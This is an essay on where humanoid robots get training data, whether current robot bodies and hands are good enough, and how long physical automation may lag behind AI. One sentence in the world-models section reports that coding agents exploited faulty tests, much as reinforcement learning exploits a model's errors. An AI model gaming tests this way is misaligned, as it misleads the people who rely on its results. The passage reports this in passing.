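Teleoperation comes closest to recording everything a robot needs. Potter's main argument for it is that the data comes from the robot itself, so it exactly matches what that robot can do. *Three Ways to Train Humanoids, and Why None Solve Execution Yet*, by the manufacturing software company Instrumental, adds that teleoperation can record forces as well as movements. But each recording ties up a robot and a person. The person often can't feel what the robot is touching, so even a recording that includes forces may show clumsy work. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings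 are useful.

Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. A person does the task with tools shaped like a robot's fingers while a camera films it. The person feels some of the resistance through the tool, but the camera doesn't capture it. In *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning*, Mitchell (2026) interviewed Generalist's founding mechanical engineer, Samantha Castellanos, about a project that fitted robots with unusual tools. Depending on the tool, she collected 2 to 80 hours of human data, with the vegetable peeler at the low end, and then needed only 4 to 80 minutes of robot data. Four minutes was enough for a tape dispenser, which the robot could then use up to ten times in a row.

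Ordinary first-person video is cheaper still, since the worker needs only a camera. In May the startup Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free, with cleaners wearing cameras under the brims of their caps (Understanding AI, *robot startups are trying everything*). *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, whose customers include three frontier AI labs, is turning to gig workers for such video. According to *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars* (Koetsier, 2026), Figure has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data, including 16 million videos.

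Video doesn't come with motor commands, so researchers have to infer them. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, but he didn't expect anyone to be able to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. Researchers at the CMU Robotics Institute have since made some progress. *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes their system, which translates people's actions in videos into movements for a robot hand with several fingers. The hand could then do a variety of real tasks.

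A model can also learn from video without reconstructing the hand, by comparing two consecutive frames and inferring a code for what happened between them. The essay *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* cites Genie, a Google DeepMind model that learned such codes from 30,000 hours of video, and DreamDojo, which used a similar method on 44,711 hours. A smaller amount of robot data can then link the codes to motor commands.

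Better algorithms are therefore making video more useful, but they can recover only what affects the picture. A model might use a sponge's shape to estimate how hard someone is squeezing it, but it can't do that for a glass, which doesn't visibly change shape.

### Practicing in simulation

Simulation supplies motor commands, contact forces and as many attempts as a company has the computing power to run. It works very well for walking. Understanding AI reports that Figure gathered years of simulated walking in a few hours and that the resulting policy worked on a physical robot. Skild trained a controller for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could keep a four-legged robot moving after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

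Handling objects is harder to simulate. Lee quotes Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, as explaining that "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer, by contrast, shifts in the hand, and whether it slips depends on friction and exactly where the fingers touch it. Goldberg warns that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

A 2017 experiment with a simulated hammer also revealed a problem with learning by trial and error. A robot that moves at random may never hit the nail and so never receive a reward. When the researchers rewarded only success, the robot didn't learn. When they added rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used a better grip, so human data was useful even though the robot could practice without limit in simulation.

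Researchers can also generate more training examples from the ones they have. MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* presents PhysicsGen, which turns a few dozen demonstrations recorded in virtual reality into nearly 3,000 simulated ones for a particular robot. The simulated demonstrations add new movements and conditions, but they can't correct inaccurate friction in the simulator.

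Developers can deal with unknown friction by varying the simulated worlds, as OpenAI did for its robot hand. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated environments. A model trained on them could put an apple on a plate with a real arm. Its developers did not test it on inserting parts or handling cloth, rope or food, and they called such tasks an open challenge. Robots in general are bad at these tasks. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple tasks they struggle with.

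Simulation is becoming useful for more tasks, though. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) writes for Nvidia that it now helps researchers teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Gears are rigid, so their contacts are easier to calculate than those of a dish towel, but cables bend, so simulation's usefulness is not limited to rigid objects.

### Learned world models

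A learned world model bases its predictions on recordings instead of equations. With enough recordings of towels, it could represent how a dish towel moves without anyone writing down the physics.

Some robots already use these predictions to choose their actions. VPP2, from the Chinese company Robotera, predicts how the scene will change and then works out the movements that would produce that change. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) reports that VPP2 took first place on RoboDojo and succeeded 58.5% of the time on real ALOHA arms with no training on that setup.

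Practicing in a world model is more difficult. Paxton (2026), introducing the podcast episode *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, explains that powerful world models often take too much computation for reinforcement learning. The episode's guests, Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt, use a large model to predict the results of the robot's actions and a small one to estimate how slight changes to those actions would alter the results. Training uses these estimates constantly, so getting them from a small model saves a lot of computation.

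Algorithms can reduce that obstacle. Inaccuracy is harder to fix. Video doesn't record forces, so a model that learns from it has no direct data about them. Reinforcement learning also tends to exploit a model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will hold, the policy is rewarded for gripping loosely and learns to do it more often. Coding agents exploited faulty tests in much the same way. Inference Magazine found it easier to imagine world models helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine motor control.

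### Robots at work

Data from working robots includes real friction, real objects and the robot's own mistakes. Goldberg prefers this source. Over four years, Ambi's package-sorting machines collected a combined 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages.

That works out to about one package every seven seconds. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so if that rate held throughout, the data contains hundreds of thousands of drops. Recording that many natural failures by teleoperation would be too expensive for any laboratory. But the 22 years of data cover only package sorting, so they include no examples of other tasks, such as laundry.

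Getting started is difficult because of what Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, described to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem": robots need data before they can do useful work, but they need to do useful work before they can collect that data. Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job and combining machine learning with older engineering methods, such as inverse kinematics and motion planning, to make the robot reliable enough to sell. The company can then move into neighboring tasks, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them.

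The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on such engineering. Goldberg himself expects models trained on data to win eventually, but he disagrees with the optimists about when. If the narrow robots sell, engineering and data collection support each other, so companies don't have to choose.

### Results from more data

The table puts the main datasets on one scale.

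| Dataset | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open set of robot demonstrations | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Allen Institute's simulated movements | 5,704 | 0.7 |
| DreamDojo's first-person video | 44,711 | 5 |
| Ambi's working robots | about 193,000 | 22 |
| Generalist's data, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| GPT-3's text, as reading time | about 15 million | 1,700 |
| All of YouTube | about 307 million | 35,000 |
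| A vision-language model's text and images | about 877 million | 100,000 |

How much another hour of data helps depends on how performance grows with data. Language models follow fairly regular scaling laws, in which error falls by a predictable factor each time the data doubles. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist looked for the same pattern in robots by comparing models that had trained on different amounts of general data. Each model then trained on the same 5.6 hours of task-specific data, collected by different people in different places. More general data led to higher success rates on real robots, but the highest rates, up to 99%, also required plenty of task-specific data.

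Generalist's *GEN-1* presents the next model, which succeeded 99% of the time on simple tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. The model was also about three times faster than the previous state of the art. Each result required one hour of robot data.

The extra hours can't explain all of that gain. Suppose failures followed the law

failure rate = *a* × *D*^(−*b*),

where *D* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* are constants. Generalist's data grew about 1.85-fold between the two models, and failures fell 36-fold, from 36% to 1%. This would make *b* nearly 6, so one more doubling would cut failures more than 50-fold again. That is too good to be true. A better model, better training or better-chosen data must have done much of the work, and automated researchers could plausibly improve all three.

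GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, needs even less data for a new task. A person demonstrates the task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, using handheld grippers, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions. 华尔街见闻 describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. It swept with a banana when given one instead of the brush, and when given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

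Ted Xiao, who worked on Gemini Robotics, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of the field. But Generalist explains that the demonstration cues a skill the model almost has already. The model can learn a new task from ten seconds of data because it has trained on more than half a million hours of other tasks. Each new task now needs far less data than before, but the total amount of training data keeps growing.

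Success rates are still low elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI reported in early December that Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark. Multiverse Computing's smaller version scored 30.8%, so a model can become smaller and better without a new fleet of robots. Like GR00T 2's large gain from a few demonstrations, this suggests that developers could get more from the data they already have.

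### Vedder's last research agenda

Vedder, a robotics researcher, expects robot learning to follow the same path as language models. Until about 2023, developers mostly trained language models on more and more web text. They then paid experts for better examples, and since 2024 they have turned to reinforcement learning, which now uses most of the computing power for training. Vedder thinks robot learning is still somewhere between the first two stages, collecting everything available and choosing good examples.

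Vedder argues that imitation won't be enough. A language model that only imitates becomes confidently wrong, because a guess that looks like the right answer scores better than admitting ignorance. It also gets causes wrong, because it observes without acting. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems by rewarding correct outcomes. Robot models have similar trouble with reliability. Developers often address it with DAgger, in which people correct the robot's mistakes and the model trains on the corrections, but Vedder considers doing this for every new task untenable.

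The remaining problem, which Vedder calls "The Last Research Agenda", is how to use reinforcement learning on robots. A language model practices on files, which a computer can restore exactly and copy thousands of times, but nobody can do that with a real kitchen. He therefore wants researchers to rebuild real scenes in a traditional simulator, which calculates motion from the laws of physics. They would train the robot's policy there, then put the improved policy back on the real robot. One advantage over a learned world model is that the same laws apply even to situations nobody has recorded.

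Other groups are working on parts of this plan. In July 2026, Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs took over SceniX, which turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing, as World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) explains. Le Fil Robotique's *Passage à l'échelle de l'apprentissage par renforcement VLA sim-vers-réel* (2026) summarizes a method that improves VLAs through reinforcement learning in 3D worlds created by generative models. Generating these worlds could spare engineers from building each scene by hand.

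But a simulation can look right and still behave wrongly. In the ENPIRE experiments, for example, two of the three coding agents solved Push-T only in simulation. Photographs of a kitchen show the shape of a drawer but not how much it sticks. Lorica (2026) observes in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulation with the properties that determine success takes a lot of labor.

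A small mismatch between simulation and reality can make a skill learned in simulation fail. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) trained a robot in simulation to pick up objects, varying the conditions to prepare it for reality. When the real table was 6 millimeters higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in only 36.7% of trials, and 53.3% ended in a safety stop. A gripper that gives way slightly on contact raised successful lifts to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%, with no further training.

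Better vision or more varied training might have prevented the problem, so it isn't a fixed limit of simulation. But it does weaken Vedder's analogy. Language models can practice mathematics under exactly the rules they will face later, whereas a robot's simulator always differs from its workplace, and a difference of a few millimeters can matter. His plan looks most promising for rigid objects and for jobs where the robot can recover from a slip.

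### What better algorithms could remove

Where a simulator is already accurate, better algorithms can greatly reduce the practice needed. *SuperMimic* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate whole-body human movements. The humanoid needed three hours of training on one graphics processor to outscore an earlier system that had trained for a week on 128. This is a huge reduction, even allowing for the faster processor. The trained policy also ran on a real Unitree robot. If automated researchers found similar improvements for handling objects, computing power would no longer limit simulated practice, but the simulator's errors would remain.

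Algorithms can also reduce the need for an accurate simulator. A robot doesn't have to know in advance how slippery a glass is if it can feel the glass slipping and tighten its grip. Training in varied simulations can teach a robot to adjust like this, but it needs a signal to respond to. With only a camera, it may not notice the slip until the glass has moved. A touch sensor could therefore replace a lot of data, so the data shortage is partly a hardware problem.

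Experience on real robots is harder to replace when nobody knows what the simulation should contain. Engineers can add worn hinges or oily brackets to a simulator once they know that these cause failures, but they usually find out when a robot fails. Smarter researchers could learn more from each failure and anticipate some failures, but they couldn't anticipate all of them from videos and drawings.

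Testers also have to measure a robot's reliability. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 successes in a row, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. For a failure rate below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 successes in a row, which takes one robot 5,000 hours, or a hundred robots 50 hours if the trials can run in parallel. A simulator can replace these trials only after enough real ones have confirmed that its failures match those of real robots. The trials take far less time than collecting 100,000 years of data, but testers have to repeat some of them whenever the job or the policy changes substantially.

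## Whether robot bodies are good enough for a better mind

When a robot drops a glass, the fault may be in its controller or its hand. One way to find out is to have a person control the robot remotely. If the person can do the job, the robot's body is good enough for it, and only the controller needs to improve.

### The teleoperation argument

The reader's reply to Inference Magazine's essay, described earlier, relies on this test. If an AI can learn to operate unfamiliar robots as quickly as people do, it can use existing robots to do whatever a remote operator can.

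Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, includes such quick learning in his definition of AGI. *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) lists "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice" among the things an AGI can do. By that definition, an AI that proves famous theorems but can't learn to operate a robot isn't an AGI. Like Binder's argument, this leaves open whether automated AI research would produce such an AGI.

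In a comment on the Spectech Newsletter, Byrnes writes that robotics companies spend a lot on algorithms and sell few robots, so each robot's price has to cover a large share of that spending. This cost per robot would almost disappear if sales grew or good algorithms became free. He therefore suggests that the price of teleoperated robots is a better guide to hardware costs.

If existing bodies were good enough, companies could already hire people in poor countries to operate robots in rich ones, and they rarely do. HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* describes a small office in Dumaguete, in the Philippines, where about six operators in virtual-reality headsets work in shifts. One of their robots repeatedly drops an empty juice bottle into a garbage can so that AI can learn the movement. This work produces training data rather than a service that customers pay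 for.

Slow work could explain why such jobs are rare. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts for 6,000 working hours, or about $3.30 an hour, and its operator earns $1 an hour. If they take six times as long as a person working on site, they cost about $26 for each hour of human work they replace. Few companies would pay that for unskilled labor, even if the robot could do everything they asked. Replacing the operator with free AI would save only $6 of the $26 if the AI were just as slow. If the AI worked at human speed, the cost would fall to $3.30.

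The rarity of these jobs is therefore good evidence that remote-controlled robots are poor value, but we can't tell from it whether the problem is the robots' bodies or the way people control them. To find out, we need to know why remote work is slow.

### What people can do through a robot

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bare hands with several ways of controlling the same pair of robot arms. They tested each method 40 times on each of ten household tasks. In the fastest remote system, the operator moved a small copy of the arms, and the copy became stiffer when a movement resembled ones that had led to failure before. The table shows average times for successful attempts at five of the tasks.

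| Task | Bare hands | VR control | Fastest remote system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping salt | 9 s | 67 s | 37 s |
| Uncapping a pen | 7 s | 52 s | 31 s |
| Pouring water | 12 s | 104 s | 78 s |
| Folding a towel | 22 s | 234 s | 157 s |
| Picking up a spoon | 19 s | 328 s | 174 s |

Across all ten tasks, the fastest remote system took four to nine times as long as bare hands, typically about six. It succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, compared with 397 for bare hands and 309 for VR control. The robot arms and hands could evidently do these tasks, and the difference between the two remote systems shows how much success depends on the controls.

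Newcomers can also learn to control a robot quickly. In *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026), seven people controlled a robot using a phone strapped to the wrist to track their hand and fingers. After two minutes of practice, all of them could move objects around, press marked piano keys, and open an egg carton and take out its contents. They took about three times as long as a person using bare hands, although that person worked at the careful pace of a demonstration.

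*DexDirect* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that controls matter. People recorded 481 successful demonstrations when they guided the robot's arm directly by hand, compared with 151 in the same time using TeleDex and 28 using AnyTeleop, which tracks the operator's hand with a camera. Nobody using AnyTeleop managed to wipe a whiteboard or type on a keyboard, because they couldn't judge the distance to the board and the robot responded too late to their keystrokes. An AI that sends commands straight to the robot would avoid some of these problems, because no system would have to infer the intended movements from video of a hand.

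Sometimes the robot itself is slow. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) measured how people moved an instrument used in eye surgery. By their fourth try, they needed a median of 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by remote control. Practice narrowed this gap, but under remote control the instrument's tip still moved at only a quarter of its manual speed. A major cause was the robot's speed limit, which would also constrain a better operator.

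The lack of touch also limits operators. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people tried six tasks with and without simple touch feedback. The feedback raised success rates on every task, by 2 to 16 percentage points. It cut the time for moving an egg by 13% but made some longer tasks slower.

An AI would have the same problem if the robot had no touch sensors. In one of the recordings that Brooks describes, numb fingertips alone made a woman take about four times as long to light a match. The slowdown in many of these tests is similar, so an AI with perfect control of a robot that can't feel might still be several times slower than a person.

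The teleoperation argument seems right that existing robot bodies can do simple tasks, but how fast they can do them is less certain. A remote operator's performance is also only a lower bound on what a body can do. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, which makes Binder's case at greater length, describes an operator using 1X's NEO humanoid to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. The language models that Artificial Analysis tested almost never got a dish into the rack. They controlled a different, simulated robot, but the contrast suggests that much of the problem is control.

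*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that many people felt betrayed because human operators had controlled NEO, a $20,000 robot, in large parts of its launch videos. The videos were misleading about the robot's mind, but they still showed what its body could do.

If control is the main problem, robots could improve quickly once the AI does. Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that a language model could operate any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors, motors or onboard chips. A software update could make a factory arm more capable. Isola adds that robots controlled this way currently perform far worse than dedicated systems.

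### Joints, touch and strength

The tests so far involve light objects and little force, which leaves out much of what people do with their hands. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a spray bottle, which the hand has to support while one finger pulls the trigger and the wrist keeps the nozzle aimed. The contacts a hand can make, sense and adjust limit what a policy can achieve.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys more than 40 robot hands. The table compares some of the survey's figures with those for a human hand and older robot hands. Most come from manufacturers, who don't all measure in the same way.

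| | Human hand | Older robot hands | Leading hands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | about 24 | 6 on many early humanoids, 20 on the Shadow hand | 20–22 |
| Touch sensors | about 17,000 | 17 and 94 on two examples | 1,500 on Xiaomi's hand |
| Load | about 20 kg for an average man | 4 kg (Shadow), 9 kg (NASA's Robonaut 2) | 30 kg claimed for Linkerbot's O30 |
| Price | | over $100,000 (Shadow) | about $6,500 (Unitree's Dex5-S) |

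Robot hands now have nearly as many degrees of freedom, the separate ways in which a hand's joints can move, as human hands. Adding more may not help much. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom gripped more reliably than simpler ones, but the benefits diminished beyond 23.

The gap in touch is still large, although counting sensors exaggerates it. In one experiment that Pei cites, a Shadow hand kept 93% of its performance after researchers removed all but 21 of its 92 touch sensors. A robot may need only a few sensors in the right places, at least for a particular task, but they have to last. Newman notes that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

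A robot hand's strength depends on the grip. A hand can carry a heavy bag with its fingers hooked under the handle and still be weak at the fingertips, where leading robot hands press with about 15 to 20 newtons. One cheap research hand can form all 33 standard human grasps, but its fingertips average only 2.1 newtons. However capable the AI controlling it, that is too little force to hold even the dry glass in the earlier example, which needs about 3 newtons from each finger.

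Stronger fingers are hard to build because of heat. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its electric current, while the heat it produces is proportional to the square of the current. Gripping twice as hard therefore produces about four times as much heat, and a finger has little room for a bigger motor or for cooling. Some designers put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, as in a human arm. This leaves room for larger motors, but the tendons rub, stretch and go slack, so the controller can no longer determine exactly where the fingers are. Better software can correct for some of this error.

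Engineers have already matched the human hand on some of these measures separately but, as Newman says, not on all of them at once.

### Wear and power

Pei concludes that durability under realistic loads is now the main limit on robot hands. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Figure found that its robot's forearm failed more often than any other part during a trial at BMW.

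Manufacturers of leading robot hands say their hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand would reach its rated life in one to two months. The Wuji Hand costs about $16,000, and its maker claims more than 300,000 grasps. If it lasted exactly 300,000, each grasp would cost about five cents, or more than $400 a day in a warehouse. A hand might outlast its rating, and replacing one worn part could be much cheaper than buying a new hand. Still, Pei thinks industrial use will require hands that last millions of grasps.

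The teleoperation argument misses the problem of durability. An operator who folds a towel with a robot hand shows that the hand can do the task, but not that it would last through a hundred thousand towels. A better controller could reduce wear by gripping more gently and avoiding collisions, but it couldn't stop the hand's tendons from fraying, and they don't repair themselves as human skin and muscle do.

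Simpler hands, with about six degrees of freedom and stiff metal linkages to drive them, are stronger, cheaper and more durable than more complex ones, and they are good enough for many factory jobs. A company can use them to move boxes and keep the more delicate hands for wiring.

Power is mainly a problem for robots that walk. Unitree says its G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge. At a sixth of a person's speed, the robot would do about 20 minutes' worth of human work in that time. Spare batteries can keep it going, and an arm bolted to the factory floor doesn't need a battery.

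### How much work needs a good hand

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that all this matters less than it seems, because most work doesn't require a humanlike hand. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, farm, weld and work in construction. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide them by sight. Robots can also be built in ways that people can't, for example with a welding torch attached directly to the arm.

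The essay estimates what it would take to automate an economy devoted to building more robots, chips and factories. More than half of the tasks would become unnecessary or could be done remotely, and another 14% consist of operating vehicles and machines or inspecting things. The remaining third require movement and manual dexterity. Factory jobs account for half of this manual work, outdoor jobs for 32%, and maintenance and repair for 18%.

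Factories are the easiest place to use a crude robot hand because engineers can change the work to suit it, for example by delivering parts in a fixed position or replacing a screw with a clip. Repairs are harder because a technician may have to reach behind a panel and connect a plug by feel, in a machine designed for human hands. The essay's guess is that today's robot bodies could not do a few percent of tasks even with AGI in control, especially work done blind and by feel, routing floppy cables, and the most dexterous manipulation.

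That figure is a guess, and the essay notes that it doesn't grade construction tasks one by one. The examples of people with prostheses are also a little too favorable, because a welder with a hook still has a human shoulder and elbow and can feel through the stump how hard the hook is pressing. Many robots have no equivalent. Teleoperation and the datasets it produces include little forceful work or tool use, so we know least about the jobs where weak hands would be the biggest problem.

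The essay's argument about incentives is better. Nobody builds an expensive general-purpose body that no software can use, so today's poor robot bodies may partly be due to poor software. Better AI would give companies a reason to build better bodies and might also help design them.

### Robots designed by AI agents

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) at MIT tested this by asking four coding agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to design small robots that could cross obstacles. The ten obstacles, which included a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, each had three levels of difficulty. The agents could use motors, standard toy-brick parts and, for some tasks, a 3D-printed part of their own design. The agents also wrote each robot's program, a fixed sequence of motor commands that used no sensors. People then built the robots that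 succeeded in simulation and filmed them on a real course.

The first simulator relied on public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tires slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh.

An agent running on Opus 5.5 then corrected the simulator. It asked people for simple measurements, such as how far they could tilt a board before a part slid off. One measurement showed that a connecting pin held less than a fifth of the load assumed in the simulator. The agent also compared videos of real and simulated runs and added effects the simulator lacked, such as gears slipping under load. It kept a change only if the simulator still predicted runs the agent had not used for the correction.

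At the two easier levels, 73% of the designs that passed in the new simulator also crossed the real course in at least one of up to three tries. The agents then watched videos of the failures and redesigned those robots, which raised the figure to 93%. At the hardest level, where there was no redesign, only 42% of the designs that passed in simulation crossed the real course.

The 15 failures fit the separate-bottleneck view, because the agents could not have learned how weak the pins were just by thinking inside the first simulator. But they needed surprisingly little physical evidence to do much better, and they chose some of the measurements themselves. This fits the cognition-first view, which predicts that a good researcher will learn a lot from each trial.

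People still did the physical work, building 135 robots and spending an estimated 240 hours on assembly, repairs and testing, or about six weeks of full-time work for one person. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, more than 120 for every robot built. If the agents were faster, assembly would take up an even larger share of the project's time.

The agents did worse when one robot had to cross every obstacle. Each agent could cross at least nine of the ten easiest obstacles using a different robot for each, but at most six using a single robot. A robot has to be light and able to hang to cross the rope, but needs a long reach for the wall. A general-purpose humanoid has to meet many more conflicting demands.

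A toy-brick robot takes about 80 minutes to assemble from parts already in the box, while a new robot hand may need custom motors that take weeks to arrive. The redesigned robots also faced the same course that the earlier versions had failed, so the 93% shows that agents can fix a known failure, but not that their next design would work the first time. Nehme and colleagues did not test the robots' durability, which is the main problem with robot hands.

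### Hardware that needs new materials

Some improvements require more than rearranging existing parts. Inference Magazine outlines a range of robot hardware projects supported by ARIA, the British research agency that funds the electronic skin described earlier.

Two more groups are working on touch. One has a conductive material in which changes in voltage show where something is pressing, and the other measures changes in magnetic fields.

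Other groups want to replace electric motors, which react slowly and work poorly when they are very small. One group is stacking layers of liquid droplets and electrodes that squeeze together when a current flows. These stacks could move finger joints precisely. Another is braiding a sleeve for muscles driven by air or liquid. A third has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle, and is trying to lower the very high voltage the material needs.

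Three more projects would reduce the number of gearboxes in a robot. One replaces the gears with magnets, one shrinks an existing magnetic actuator, and one uses clutches to send power from a single gearbox to several joints.

AI would probably speed up these projects by very different amounts. Physicists understand magnets well, so an AI could compare thousands of arrangements in simulation before anyone builds one. The rubbery muscle is harder to speed up. An AI could suggest materials that need less voltage, but models that predict how a new material behaves need experimental data, and somebody has to make the samples. Simulations may also leave out the tiny flaws that determine whether a sample survives years of bending.

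In a durability test, a hand that closes every two seconds completes a million grasps in 23 days. Testing ten designs one after another, each for the full million, would take less than eight months. Engineers could shorten this by testing several designs at once, and bad designs would often break early. More intelligence can't make the hand close faster without changing the test, but a good engineer, human or AI, would need to test fewer designs. Making each prototype would add time, and a new material could add much more, because someone has to learn to produce it consistently before a factory can use it.

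## How long physical automation may lag behind cognitive automation

The lag between cognitive and physical automation is the time from when AI can do nearly all cognitive work to when machines do most physical work. Once a robot can do a useful job in a demonstration, companies still have to make it reliable, fast and safe, sell it at a price customers will pay, and build millions of copies before such robots can take over much of the world's physical work.

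### Reliability and speed

Suppose a job has ten steps, a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the robot finishes the job with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. A robot that repeats a one-minute job around the clock would fail about 140 times a day. To finish 99% of its jobs, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, making a tenth as many mistakes.

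A robot that detects its mistakes can fail less often without becoming more precise, though retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass. If the robot detects nine out of ten mistakes and can retry the step once, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11% (0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01)). It then finishes 98.9% of its jobs and fails about 16 times a day. General models could help detect mistakes, since Astra could often tell from a new image that something had gone wrong.

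Retries also take time, and factories have little to spare. A robot on the BMW line described earlier has 37 seconds to load each part. Astra's faster assembly runs took almost two minutes per pair of parts, and people who control robots remotely typically take about six times as long as they would with bare hands. A factory could put several slow robots side by side, but it would have to pay for all of them. Speed is mainly a problem for general-purpose robots, because machines designed for one job are much quicker. Ambi's have averaged about one package every seven seconds.

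### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars provide the best measurements of how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a large service. In 2005 a Stanford car drove itself 132 miles through the Mojave Desert to win a race run by DARPA, an American defense research agency. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police.

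The total then doubled about every five months. By the end of June 2026 it was 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open in 14 cities by September. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week that month, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

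Even so, Waymo drives only about one in every 16,000 of the miles Americans travel by road. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the company's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. Twenty-one years after the desert race, the technology works well but has automated almost none of the country's driving.

Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82% lower. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with federal regulators, and Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so we can't assume they would do as well elsewhere.

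The history of self-driving cars could lead us to overestimate the lag for robots. Human researchers did the work, mostly before today's general models existed, and a robot that sorts laundry can start work while it still makes mistakes that would be unacceptable in a car. But self-driving had advantages that general-purpose robots lack. Factories were already making millions of reliable cars, and driving is a single task with written rules. This history is good evidence that widespread use can come decades after a demonstration when people do the engineering, but it is much weaker evidence about how long automated researchers would need.

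### Safety approval

California requires permits for driverless taxis, but a factory owner can usually install an industrial arm without asking a regulator about that particular robot, and can put a fence around it. An emergency stop halts the arm, whereas a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was working on a separate safety standard for robots that have to balance. A fenced area may be enough for a humanoid that moves boxes, but not for one that helps a nursing-home resident out of bed, because it has to touch the resident.

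Proving that a machine rarely hurts anyone takes a lot of experience. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 5 million miles. Waymo's first million miles therefore gave almost no evidence about such crashes. To be 95% confident of beating the human rate, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so the same test for deaths would take about 240 million miles without one.

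Household robots have no such benchmark, because nobody records how often people injure each other per hour of housework. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a robot causes less than one serious injury in 5 million hours, testers would need 15 million hours without one. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take about five years to log those hours, while 100,000 robots would take less than three weeks. But no responsible regulator would allow 100,000 unproven robots into people's homes. Companies will probably have to expand in stages, as Waymo did, even if the robot is safe from the start.

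### How quickly robots could pay for more robots

Forethought estimates how fast robots could multiply once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which triples its output, and Forethought assumes that it would also be twice as productive as an average worker. It would then do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would repay that in

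$100,000 / $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

However, the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because a factory normally spreads its construction cost over many years of production. If robots double every year, most factories have to be new, and each has to earn back its cost much sooner. Suppose factories normally recover their cost over ten years, and that this accounts for a share *f* of the robot's price. The doubling time *T*, in years, then satisfies

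240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × 10/*T*].

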